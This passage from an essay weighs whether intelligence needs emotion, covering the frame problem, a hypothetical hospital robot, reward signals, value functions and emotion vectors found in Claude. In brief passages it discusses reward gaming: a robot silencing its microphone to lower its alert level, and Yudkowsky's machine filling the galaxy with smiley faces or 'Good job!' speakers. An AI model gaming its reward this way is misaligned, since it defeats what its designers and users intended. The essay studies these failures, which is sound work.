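The original frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, was a technical problem in logic. When a robot moves a cup, the cup's position changes but the colour of the walls doesn't. Logic alone doesn't guarantee that the walls stay the same, so a programmer has to state this explicitly. For a robot with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts to track, that could mean nearly 100,000 statements about what doesn't change. Researchers have solved this problem, but Seager says in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that several philosophical ones remain, all about detecting what is relevant.

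An agent that knows many facts needs only a few of them at any moment, but it is hard to see how it could tell that a fact is irrelevant without first retrieving it and thinking about it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to deal with a ticking bomb but spends its time considering everything it knows. If the robot knows a million facts and checks each in a thousandth of a second, it needs about 17 minutes, which is too long if the bomb goes off in ten. Sometimes two facts matter only in combination, and checking every pair would take about 16 years.

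The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions prevent this paralysis by "controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning." A frightened person, for example, notices the exits and doesn't think about their tax return. De Sousa thought emotions temporarily shut out most of what a person knows so that they have less to consider, and he compared this to the way vision ignores most of a person's knowledge. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Dennett thought de Sousa's idea was promising but regretted that nobody had explained concretely how to build it. Jason Megill and Jon Cogburn argued in 2005 that emotion plays a prominent part in protecting people from the frame problem.

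Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, separates two parts of de Sousa's proposal, that emotions make things stand out and that they shut out the rest of what a person knows. Emotions can do the first without the second, just by marking something as good or bad. Shutting out knowledge saves time and effort, which helps when someone has to jump away from a snake. But Dennett's robot would probably do better to use its knowledge, such as where the escape routes are and how hard bombs are to defuse. An emotion that shuts out what a person knows can also mislead them, as when visitors to the Grand Canyon are afraid on a platform they know is safe.

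Ransom makes a more basic objection in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*. She distinguishes between finding what is relevant in a familiar kind of situation and recognising which situation one is in. Having no milk in the fridge is relevant to someone at the supermarket, for example, but not if an earthquake starts while they are there. Ransom accepts that emotions can help once a person knows the situation, by drawing attention to some options and ruling out others. But she thinks emotions can't identify the situation, because whether something is good or bad usually depends on it, so the person has to recognise the situation before they can have the right emotion. A knife is helpful when someone is making supper, but threatening in the hand of an attacker.

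A defender could point out that a rabbit flees from a hawk whatever else is going on. Ransom replies that few things are as consistently bad for people as hawks are for rabbits, and that a reflex isn't the flexible intelligence the frame problem is about.

Her argument succeeds against the claim that emotion solves the whole problem. She also concludes that emotion doesn't help people recognise a situation, which seems too strong, because recognition can happen in stages. Someone who glimpses a curved shape in the grass may feel afraid, look more closely, and see a garden hose. The fear came from a wrong guess, but it helped them find out what the shape was. However, their eyes and memory had to produce that guess before the fear could begin, so they had begun to pick out what mattered before they felt afraid.

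The patients with ventromedial damage are also a problem for de Sousa's proposal. Ransom points out that in the laboratory they find reasonable solutions to moral and social problems from among many possibilities. If only emotion kept people from being overwhelmed by irrelevant facts, these patients should have been unable to begin, but Elliot's trouble came later, when he had to choose.

There are also ways to ignore most information that don't seem emotional. A search engine builds an index in advance showing which pages contain which words, so when someone types a question, it can go straight to a small fraction of the billions of pages. This is a much easier problem than recognising an emergency, because the user supplies the topic, but it shows that an agent can avoid considering everything by organising its knowledge in advance. The frame problem therefore establishes that an intelligent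 system needs some way to find what is relevant, and emotion is one candidate for doing part of this.

### Too little time to calculate

Even an agent that knows which facts are relevant has to decide what to do with them. It must choose for itself which of its possible goals to act on now. Gros calls this the motivational problem. His 2011 argument for emotion starts from the premise that an agent will always be short of information, time and computing power.

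In principle, an agent could have a single long-term utility function, a formula that scores every possible future, and always choose the action with the highest expected score. Gros doubts that anyone could write such a formula for a general intelligence, or that the agent could work out the best action quickly enough. Prediction and gathering information are generally NP-hard, which means that the work required by any known exact method can grow enormously with the size of the problem. A faster computer would help, but the agent would still have information about only a tiny part of the world. It therefore has to pursue short-term goals that approximate the long-term one, and it needs some way to switch between them.

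Gros thinks emotions help people choose their goals and direct their attention. Someone who tries to win at chess against a rival may try to lose to their own young child without making it obvious. The rules are the same in both games, but the player's feelings about the opponent change which moves are good.

The brain could carry out such changes through chemicals called neuromodulators, which include dopamine, serotonin, norepinephrine and acetylcholine. They spread through large regions and change how whole populations of neurons behave, such as how easily they fire, how strongly they respond to stimuli and how fast their connections change during learning. They act alongside the fast signals between particular neurons that make up most of the brain's detailed work. Gros compares this to a system in which fast variables do the thinking and slow variables set the mode in which it happens.

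Two of these modes are exploiting, in which an animal is focused and decisive, and exploring, in which it is curious, easily distracted and ready to learn. The calculation with two levers in an earlier section showed when exploring is worthwhile. A neuromodulator can shift the whole animal from one mode to the other at once, but it doesn't make that calculation. Gros adds that an animal needs a reasonable balance of foraging, rest, social contact and exploration over the day, rather than as much as possible of any one.

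Gros doesn't count all such control as emotional. He describes one proposal in which an emotional control state has a preferred level, while a neutral one does not. An angry person, for example, tries to become less angry and finds it rewarding to succeed. The argument doesn't require the anger to feel like anything, and Gros expressly leaves out the experience of emotion.

He is convincing about scarcity, which more computing power won't remove. But he moves too quickly from the need for approximations to the need for emotion. A fixed timetable divides up a day without any emotion, and Simon's queue handles many of the remaining choices. Similarly, a chess program could have the goal of giving a child an enjoyable game and calculate that it should lose narrowly.

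Someone could ask why the program should care about the child's enjoyment. If the answer is a further goal, they can ask the same about that one. An agent therefore can't derive all its goals by reasoning and has to start with at least one. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, emphasise that people have several independent motives, not a single top goal from which the others follow. But a goal that an agent starts with isn't necessarily an emotion. The imaginary mind that Yudkowsky and Soares described wanted 200 alien things, and it only used those goals to add up a score.

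Gros also argues that any universal intelligence may need an emotional system, because in the advanced intelligences we know, that system controls both what to learn and how to learn it. This is a version of the argument from history and has the same weakness as the other versions.

Gros's conclusion is also narrower than his paper's title suggests, because he distinguishes focused AI from universal intelligence. Focused AI, such as Deep Blue, handles one domain, and its builders give it as much knowledge of that domain as they can. A universal intelligence can apply the same equipment to almost any task, as a child's brain does when learning first to walk and later to read. Engineers might try to approach universal intelligence by connecting hundreds of focused programs to a selector that picks the right one for each job. Gros calls this selector a placebo for the motivational problem, because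 people would still have to supply the goals.

Gros's argument therefore applies to machines that choose their own goals, and he accepts that most commercial users don't want such machines. He suspected that focused AI might always give a better return on investment. The argument wouldn't apply to a system that could do nearly anything but only on request, and this exception matters a great deal for AI built since 2011. A robot whose goal is to carry out requests has a good reason to wait for one, though Gros finds it implausible that a hyper-intelligent robot would wait emotionless in a corner until its human boss called.

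### Ways to think

Minsky made emotion even more central to intelligence in his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*. He rejected the usual division between emotion and thinking, and argued that emotions are different ways to think, each suited to a kind of problem. In his model, the mind has many resources and a set of selectors that turn them on according to the problem it recognises. We call the mind angry when it has replaced caution and detailed planning with speed and force.

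This is a good explanation of how emotion could make a mind more intelligent. A person with only one method gets stuck when it fails. Frustration with a mathematics problem may lead someone to stop repeating a method that isn't working and instead try a simpler version, look for a similar problem they have already solved, or ask for help.

However, plenty of ordinary software switches methods too. A route planner may try a fast approximate search and, if that finds nothing, start a slower, more thorough one. If this kind of switching counts as an emotion, then claim (a), that high intelligence needs something that does what emotions do, is almost certainly true. But a builder then learns from it only that an intelligent machine should have more than one method and some way to choose between them. If switching doesn't count, we need to know what anger has that the route planner lacks, and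 describing emotions as "ways to think" is too vague to identify the difference.

### Why robots will have emotions, and whether they need them

Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher who became an AI researcher, has argued that intelligent systems need control mechanisms and that emotions may be only a by-product of these. His 1981 paper with Monica Croucher, *Why robots will have emotions*, seems at first to support the opposite view. He thinks the belief that emotions are necessary rests partly on wishful thinking and loose definitions.

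In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) described emotions as complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. When something satisfies or threatens one motive, or a person merely imagines that it does, this can disturb the processes that other motives started. For example, a student waiting for exam results may try to read a novel but keep being distracted by the thought of failing. Sloman and Croucher argued that understanding such an emotion requires understanding motives and the design of the whole mind.

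Sloman summarised the idea in a message to an internet discussion group in January 1990 and credited Simon with an earlier version. An agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a complicated and unpredictable world, needs certain mechanisms that "INCIDENTALLY" (his capitals) make it capable of emotional states. So robots of this kind will be able to have emotions without their designers adding any, but having emotions may not make them work any better.

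Computers already have by-products like this. When a computer runs too many programs for its memory, it can spend most of its time moving data between memory and disk, which engineers call thrashing. Thrashing results from a useful mechanism that lets computers run programs larger than their memory, but computers don't need thrashing itself.

Simon and Sloman largely agree about the mechanisms involved. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place both in a tradition that sees emotions as disturbances accompanying interruptions and conflicts among goals. But Simon emphasised that interruptions are usually helpful. For example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft stops what he is doing and begins a long, well-organised response. Simon thought emotion became harmful mainly when a stimulus was so intense and persistent that it kept interrupting the response to it. He used "emotion" for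 the whole interrupt system, which an agent in a dangerous world can hardly do without, whereas Sloman's by-product argument concerns the disturbance, which no agent needs.

In the 1990 message, Sloman also distinguished kinds of emotion more carefully than most of this literature does. He thought that to feel an emotion, an agent needs additional mechanisms for monitoring itself. The full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled, would also require a body like ours or a simulation of its feedback. But he thought that a mind with hardly any body could, given the right design, be excited about a coming mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed.

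His complaint about loose definitions is easy to confirm. Simon uses "emotion" to mean an interruption, de Sousa a way of making things stand out, Gros a slow change that affects the whole brain, and Minsky a way of thinking. Proving that a machine needs one of these doesn't prove that it needs the others, although all four conclusions can be stated as "intelligence needs emotion". It is harder to know how much wishful thinking there is, and a person who hopes that machines will have emotions may still have a good argument.

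### A low battery and a fire alarm

Suppose a hospital robot is carrying blood samples to a ward. It has 20 percent of its charge left and uses 1 percent for each minute of driving. The ward is 9 minutes away, and the charger is 6 minutes past the ward. The robot's rule is to reach the charger with at least 3 percent left. If it delivers the samples first, it will reach the charger with 5 percent, so its scheduler puts the delivery before charging.

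Then a fire alarm sounds, and the robot has to clear the corridor. If charging takes 45 minutes and the alarm joined the end of the queue, the robot would respond an hour later. It needs Simon's interrupt system, which makes it stop its current task and wait in a side room. The trip there and back uses 4 percent of the battery, leaving 16 percent. Delivering the samples first, as planned, would now get it to the charger with only 1 percent, so it asks a nurse to take them and goes to charge.

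So far, the robot has needed priorities, deadlines, subtraction and the ability to interrupt itself. Calling this scheduler emotional would not help explain its behaviour. Li and colleagues use the term "anxiety-like" for the behaviour of a humanoid robot, the iCub, which becomes more cautious and moves less as its battery runs down. They explain that it behaves this way because a low battery threatens its task, without anyone having programmed an emotion. But if the robot is only adjusting its plans to its remaining charge, it need not be anxious, just as a careful driver can save fuel without being anxious.

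Now suppose the alarm also raises the robot's alert level, a number, from 0 to 1, and the level then halves every ten minutes. While the level is high, the robot drives more slowly, checks its microphone more often, turns down optional jobs and keeps a larger reserve of charge. It also gives recent events more weight when it learns which corridors to avoid. Ten minutes after the alarm stops, the robot pauses at a faint beep it would normally ignore. The zebrafish that smelled an alarm substance behaved in much the same way.

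At this point it is reasonable to start calling the scheduler emotional, in the functional sense, because the state outlasts its cause and changes the robot's attention, learning and choices together. The state also does a simple version of what neuromodulators do in the brain, since one signal reaches many parts of the system and changes how they all work.

The robot could manage without the alert level by working out each setting separately from the information it has. If 20 kinds of event each affected 50 settings, its designers would need 1,000 connections. With the alert level, they would need 20 connections into it and 50 out, or 70 altogether. But a fire and an intruder could produce the same alert level, and the robot should probably respond to them differently. The designers could add a second number, and perhaps a third, which would give the robot a small set of distinct emotions.

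This is probably the best argument in this section for functional emotions, because it explains why an agent with limited resources would have a few broad states and not just a long list of priorities. But it shows only that such states are efficient, not that they are necessary. A machine that had the resources for all 1,000 connections, or could learn them, might respond more precisely without the shared state. The argument also works only if several settings usually need to change together, as they do in an emergency. A chess program has less use for a shared alert level because much less about its situation changes.

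Experiments haven't yet settled how useful such designs are. Li and colleagues describe a path-planning system in which a robot's emotional state changed its speed and how close it came to things. The robot moved at a significantly different speed from an ordinary one and took a different time to finish, but this doesn't show that it performed better. They also describe a memory network that groups what it learns partly by emotional similarity. It scored 51.1 percent on one dataset, against 46.1 percent for a version without the emotional part, and 89.3 percent against 80.0 on another. However, researchers developed this line of work to recognise people's emotions, where information about emotion should help, so it is weak evidence about whether the hospital robot would deliver samples more reliably.

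The same robot can illustrate what Sloman has in mind. If the alarm repeats every 10 seconds and the robot takes 12 seconds to make a new plan, each alarm interrupts the planning before it is complete, and the robot stays in the corridor, starting over each time. A person in this state might say they were too panicked to think. No designer would want this behavior, and a rule to ignore repeats of the same alarm for a minute would fix it.

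If the robot could also notice and report that it had restarted its plan 30 times, it would have some of the self-monitoring that Sloman thinks feeling requires. This self-monitoring would let the robot ask for help, but it wouldn't show that the robot felt anything.

The proposal that Gros describes sets a stricter test, under which the alert level would count as an emotion only if the robot preferred a low level and acted to lower it, as an angry person tries to calm down. Such a robot might leave a noisy corridor sooner, but it could also lower the level by switching off its microphone. Li and colleagues report a similar worry, that an AI with negative emotions might put managing its own state ahead of its task. The hospital would be safer with a robot whose goal is a clear corridor and that uses the alert level only to achieve that goal.

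## Is the reward signal in machine learning a kind of emotion?

The hospital robot's designers would have to add its alert level, but many machines already learn from a score that is high when they do well and low when they do badly. This score looks a little like pleasure and pain. If it counts as an emotion, those machines already have emotions, and it becomes much easier to argue that intelligence needs them.

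Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, used the word in this way in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He argued that intelligence depends on learning, and that learning needs values, "called emotions in humans", which reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. In animals, these values include eating, reproducing and avoiding pain. In a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Hibbard (2002) wrote that intelligent machines must have emotions of this kind, but that building machines that mimic human emotions would be suicidal. He thought natural selection had made people selfish, and he wanted machines with no values in their own interest. He therefore accepted a version of claim (a), that high intelligence needs something that serves the function of emotions, but not claim (b), that it needs human-like emotions.

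He took this use of "emotion" from the scientists Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, and admitted that other neuroscientists used the word differently. James Rogers, another member of the list, gave emotions a smaller role. He thought they mainly give a newborn animal its first goals, so that it starts interacting with the world and has something to learn from. If Rogers was right, a machine might need emotions only to begin learning, or not at all if its makers supplied the goals.

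Hibbard knew that rewards alone don't make a learner intelligent. A reward often arrives long after the behaviour that earned it, with many other behaviours in between, and the learner has to work out which one to credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hibbard proposed that brains solve it by simulating events, since an animal can imagine an action and its distant result within a few seconds. He thought consciousness evolved as this simulator. His proposal would support claim (c), that high intelligence needs feeling, only if the simulation had to be conscious. He doesn't show that it does, and a chess program also simulates future moves.

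### A galaxy of smiley faces

Hibbard's 2001 article also made a safety proposal in which simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional value. In 2006 Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter. The two men argued by email, mainly about whether a machine rewarded for human happiness would end up with the goal its makers intended, and only indirectly about whether machines need emotions.

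In his chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might treat a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human, and fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

In an email of 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as intended. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. "Human smiles are good" fits all the examples, but so does "anything with a smile shape is good". A machine may be able to distinguish a person from a smiley face and still classify both as good. More intelligence won't correct this, because the examples don't show which rule was intended.

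Hibbard (2006) replied that people agree overwhelmingly about what is human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. By then he had given up on fixing in advance how the machine would recognize happiness. Yudkowsky had already considered rewarding agreement, and imagined the machine making tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" His distinction is sound, because a machine can learn exactly what people mean by happiness without being motivated by it. Hibbard's reply therefore answers the worry about what the machine would understand better than the worry about what goals it would have.

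Yudkowsky and Hibbard spent only a few sentences on their disagreement about intelligence. Yudkowsky said that what he would call reinforcement learning is not adequate for intelligence, but he set the matter aside because he expected Hibbard to count any missing ingredient he named as part of reinforcement learning. Hibbard did define the term very broadly, as a general kind of problem that many algorithms, including ones not yet invented, might solve. His examples included natural selection, in which survival reinforces mutations, and the scientific method, in which successful predictions reinforce theories.

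### Learning from a chess blunder

Reinforcement learning usually means that a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. A chess program might receive a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. If it learned only from this final reward, it would have trouble identifying which of its 40 moves had lost the game.

A value function helps by estimating how much reward the program can expect from the present position onward. Here that is simply the chance of winning. After each move, the program can compare its old estimate with its new one, using a formula that Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) give in *Le Critique*:

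error = reward + discount × next value − current value.

The discount is a number from 0 to 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. It can be 1 in chess, where a win on move 60 is worth as much as a win on move 30.

Suppose the program puts its chance of winning at 0.6, then blunders, and now puts it at 0.2. The game isn't over, so the reward is 0, and the error is

0 + 1 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

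The program then corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate becomes 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.56. If the program made the same blunder in ten games and the later estimate stayed at 0.2, the earlier one would fall to about 0.34. The correction also spreads to earlier positions. If the position one move earlier was also valued at 0.6, it now leads to a position worth 0.56, which produces another small error. Many programs use the same errors to change how they play, so a move followed by a large negative error becomes less likely.

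People understandably compare this with emotion. A human player who blunders feels dismay immediately, before losing the game, and remembers the position next time.

### Dopamine and pleasure

This error closely resembles the dopamine signal in Bennett's account of early vertebrates. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect fruit juice after a cue such as a light. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the light meant, the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, the neurons fired less than usual when it was due.

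If the juice has a value of 1 and we ignore the discount, the formula produces the same pattern. Unexpected juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and fully expected juice gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. An unexpected light that predicts juice gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and expected juice that doesn't arrive gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

This is good evidence that brains and machines can learn in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that the error is an emotion. Interfering with an animal's dopamine changes how hard it will work for food but has little effect on the facial reactions that show whether it likes the taste. Dopamine therefore seems closer to wanting than to pleasure. People's reports of how they feel while learning also depend on more than the error, including the reward itself and what they could have had instead.

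The theory of dopamine is still changing too. Studies of rats and people suggest that dopamine also carries information about features of a reward that don't affect its value. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* lists other problems, including that the theory does not easily explain how animals learn about several rewards at once. The paper proposes that dopamine helps the brain pursue reward without straying too far from its default behaviour.

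### Sutskever's suggestion

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the comparison in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a case of brain damage much like Elliot's and suggested that the human value function is "modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution", and that this may be important for being effective in the world.

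Sutskever explained that a value function would let a language model learn before it finishes an answer. In the simplest kind of training, the model may take many thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A value function could show after a thousand steps that an approach was failing, so the model could immediately learn to avoid it. He thinks people judge their own progress this way all the time. A teenager learning to drive gets no score, but can tell immediately how badly the driving is going and is ready for the road after about ten hours.

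Sutskever made two qualifications that greatly weaken the argument for necessity. When Patel asked whether a model might acquire such a function in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, Sutskever said it could, but that this wasn't certain. He later said that a value function makes reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything it does can be done more slowly without it.

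Learning "more slowly" might still mean never succeeding in practice. An agent that needs 20 correct moves in a row and tries moves at random, like the one in an earlier section, could take longer to succeed than anyone would be willing to run it. So a value function could be necessary in practice for some tasks, even if it is never necessary in principle. Experiments would have to determine whether this is true for language models.

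Critics have mostly objected to the comparison with emotion. Sutskever thinks emotions work in so many situations, including ones our ancestors never met, because they are fairly simple. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) replies that emotions only seem simple because most people understand them poorly. Few people, for example, can explain the difference between envy and jealousy. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, emotions work somewhat like value functions, but they carry more information than one number and can point people to things they have missed.

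This second criticism is the stronger one. An insult and a falling rock call for very different responses, but a single number, like the hospital robot's single alert level, can't represent that difference. The same critic doubts that a system needs emotions if it is sufficiently aware of its situation by other means, and reports having used logic to do what boredom normally does.

Sutskever also said that emotions make people tire of one reward and pursue another, which fits poorly with his comparison of emotion to a value function. A value function estimates how much reward is coming, but tiring of a reward changes what counts as one. This is closer to the goal-switching that Simon and Gros described.

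### Value functions since the interview

Sutskever said in 2025 that value functions were not prominent in current practice, although he expected them to become so. They had once been standard in training language models. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says that engineers moved away from them because an accurate one is difficult and expensive to train at the scale of language models.

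The popular replacement needs no value function. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a credit of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every word in an answer receives the same credit, so when a wrong answer begins with excellent reasoning, training discourages that reasoning too.

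Shan and colleagues tried to do better with a value function that reasons in words before it estimates the chance of success on a scale from 0 to 10. On six sets of mathematics problems, methods with value functions learned from fewer examples than methods without them, and the reasoning version did best in the long run. Ordinary value functions, which give a number straight away, were hardly more accurate with 14 billion parameters than with 0.6 billion.

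Venkatraman and colleagues got more mixed results with a small language model. An ordinary value function beat the group average on a collection of reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on a task about predicting what computer programs do. A value function with extra information did best on every task. It helped most in sudoku, where it was given the solved grid and the model was not. Without the solved grid, judging whether a half-finished puzzle is going well requires solving much of it.

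Other researchers are finding ways to give credit to individual steps without a learned value function. *VICT* (2026) keeps the comparison within a group and changes only the signal used to reinforce actions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for a single step with credit for the whole attempt, and adjusts the mixture as it goes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains why neither learned value functions nor comparisons of final scores have become the clear choice. Value estimates tend to be badly biased on long tasks with few rewards, but comparing only final scores can't separate the decisive actions from the irrelevant ones.

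These results support Sutskever's second qualification. Value functions often speed up learning, and language models can learn a great deal without them.

The evidence on his first qualification is thinner. Shan and colleagues found that GPT-5, a strong model with extensive pretraining, was bad at predicting whether another model would finish a solution correctly unless it knew enough about that model. This makes sense because the value of a position depends on who is playing. A beginner may lose a chess position that a grandmaster would win. Pretraining therefore doesn't automatically provide an accurate value function for any given learner, though a model might still learn to judge its own chances.

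### Which part would be the emotion?

People who compare emotion to reinforcement learning mean different parts of it. Hibbard meant the values that determine rewards, while Sutskever meant something that modulates the value function. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) identifies happiness with the prediction error, though it calls this theory very preliminary. Right after the chess blunder, the reward is 0, the value is 0.2 and the error is −0.4, so the program could be indifferent, gloomy or badly upset, depending on whether we define emotion as reward, value or error. If happiness is the error, a program that always wins and always expects to win is never happy. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks whether the reward function corresponds to anything in people.

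It also matters when the machine uses the signal. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that in a simple network, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input. The training program then adjusts the parameters, but the reward doesn't affect how the network handled that input. Butlin thinks the value network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a more interesting case because it evaluates possible future positions during the game and so affects which moves the program makes.

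Under the definition used so far, a functional emotion has to change attention, learning and choice. A reward used only in training changes learning but plays no part once training ends. The same is true of the value function that could see the solved sudoku grid, which helped train the model but wouldn't be available when the model was given a new puzzle. AlphaGo's value network comes closer because it influences both which positions the program examines and which move it picks. Goldenberg (2026), *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, sets a stricter test, in which an emotion must reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation together, as it does in animals. AlphaGo's value network fails this test, since a bad position doesn't make the program generally hasty or cautious.

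Some definitions are much looser. *Ethical Issues in Artificial Reinforcement Learning* quotes the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers elicit and that have particular functions. If that includes any reward signal in a machine, then "intelligence needs emotion" means little more than "a learner needs to find out how well it is doing", which hardly anyone disputes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined a mind with 200 alien wants as an example of a mind without emotions, but it would count as emotional under this definition because it learns from disappointing scores. If we also accept Hibbard's broad idea of reinforcement learning, natural selection would have emotions too.

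Defining emotion broadly enough to include reward signals settles the argument only by leaving out what people were arguing about. Someone who accepts this definition still doesn't know whether an intelligent machine would have moods, get bored, or care about anyone. The definition also makes the history of animals irrelevant, because a small program that learns noughts and crosses has as much emotion, in this sense, as a chimpanzee's reward system.

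The related but more ambitious "reward is enough" hypothesis, as the philosopher Julia Haas explains, holds that maximising reward is sufficient to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. Even if this is true, reward may not be the only route to those abilities.

The comparison is still useful if we keep it narrow. A machine with a long task and a distant reward will usually learn faster if it gets feedback on its progress along the way, and emotions probably provide some of this feedback in people. Engineers can test the claim about machines by training the same model with and without a value function. But the comparison only concerns efficiency, and it leaves out most of what people mean by fear, anger or love.

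### Does reward training create pleasure and pain?

Even if the reward signal isn't an emotion, training on it might lead a machine to develop something more like one. In people, a burnt hand, a lost game and an insult all feed into the same sense of good and bad. In a footnote to their essay on curiosity for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some older reinforcement learning systems look a little like this. Engineers also use reinforcement learning to train modern reasoning models, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this gives the models the same sort of central pleasure-and-pain system, because the models' architecture is so different from the brain's. They also doubt that such a system would be the most effective design, so an AI that had one and could reflect on itself might not keep it.

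*How's it going?* describes an experiment at New York University, with the philosopher David Chalmers, that bears on this doubt. The researchers trained language models to move through mazes of emoji that had no obvious emotional meaning. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a penalty, and reaching a receipt did neither. The researchers then compared the models' internal activity on moves that led to the ruler with their activity on moves that led to the card index.

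The two patterns pointed in nearly opposite directions, so the researchers combined them into a single line from good to bad. Concepts of pleasant and unpleasant emotions fell towards opposite ends. When a model answered questions about mathematics and other subjects, its activity was further towards the good end for right answers than for wrong ones, even when it was equally confident in both. Pushing the activity along the line changed how positive the model's language was, how confident it seemed, how often it went back over its reasoning and how often it refused requests. The results held when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji.

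This counts against the strongest form of the doubt, since a reward for reaching a ruler affected a general sense of good and bad unrelated to rulers. But the same line had similar effects in models that had never seen the mazes, including models that had only been pretrained. Reward training seems to have used something the models had already learned from human writing, much as Sutskever thought possible. The researchers don't claim that the models feel anything, and one of them doubts that a trained model likes the rewarded emoji outside the maze.

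A better test of whether reward alone leads to such a system would use a network never trained on human writing. If it developed a common good-or-bad signal across many unrelated tasks, Yudkowsky and Soares would probably be wrong about where reinforcement learning leads. They could still be right that a more capable machine would find a better way to do the same job.

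## Have today's AI systems become intelligent without emotions?

In 2011, when Gros called the mammalian brain the only existing example of an advanced cognitive system, even the best machines were specialists. The best AI systems of late 2026 can do many different things. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models can now finish, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on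 the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

Today's AI systems are highly intelligent by any reasonable standard, and unlike Deep Blue, they aren't limited to one game. Nobody designed emotions into them, but researchers have found patterns inside language models that correspond to emotions. These patterns make it much less clear that the systems are the example of intelligence without emotions that Yudkowsky needs.

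### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. It assigns a probability to every possible token. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to reduce these errors.

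Emotion isn't part of this procedure, but recognizing characters' emotions improves the predictions. Suppose a character in a novel has just read an eviction notice, and the next word is either "begged" or "nodded". Half the characters in such scenes are desperate and beg 80 percent of the time, while the other half are calm and beg 10 percent of the time. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving "begged" a probability of 45 percent, and its average error is 0.99 bits, about the same as for a coin toss. A model that can tell them apart reduces the average error to 0.60 bits. Gradient descent will therefore tend to build internal patterns that distinguish desperate characters from calm ones.

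*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the full version of Anthropic's April report, gives this as the likely reason language models represent emotions. In the next stage, post-training, developers teach the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

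### Desperation and calm inside Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models of 2025. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion they calculated

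emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all the emotions.

If a model's activity consisted of just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) in stories about fear and (3, 2) across all the stories, the vector for fear would be the difference, (2, 0). A real model has thousands of numbers at each stage of its processing. The researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral dialogues.

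The vectors respond to the meaning of a message, not just its wording. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, although only the number in the message had changed.

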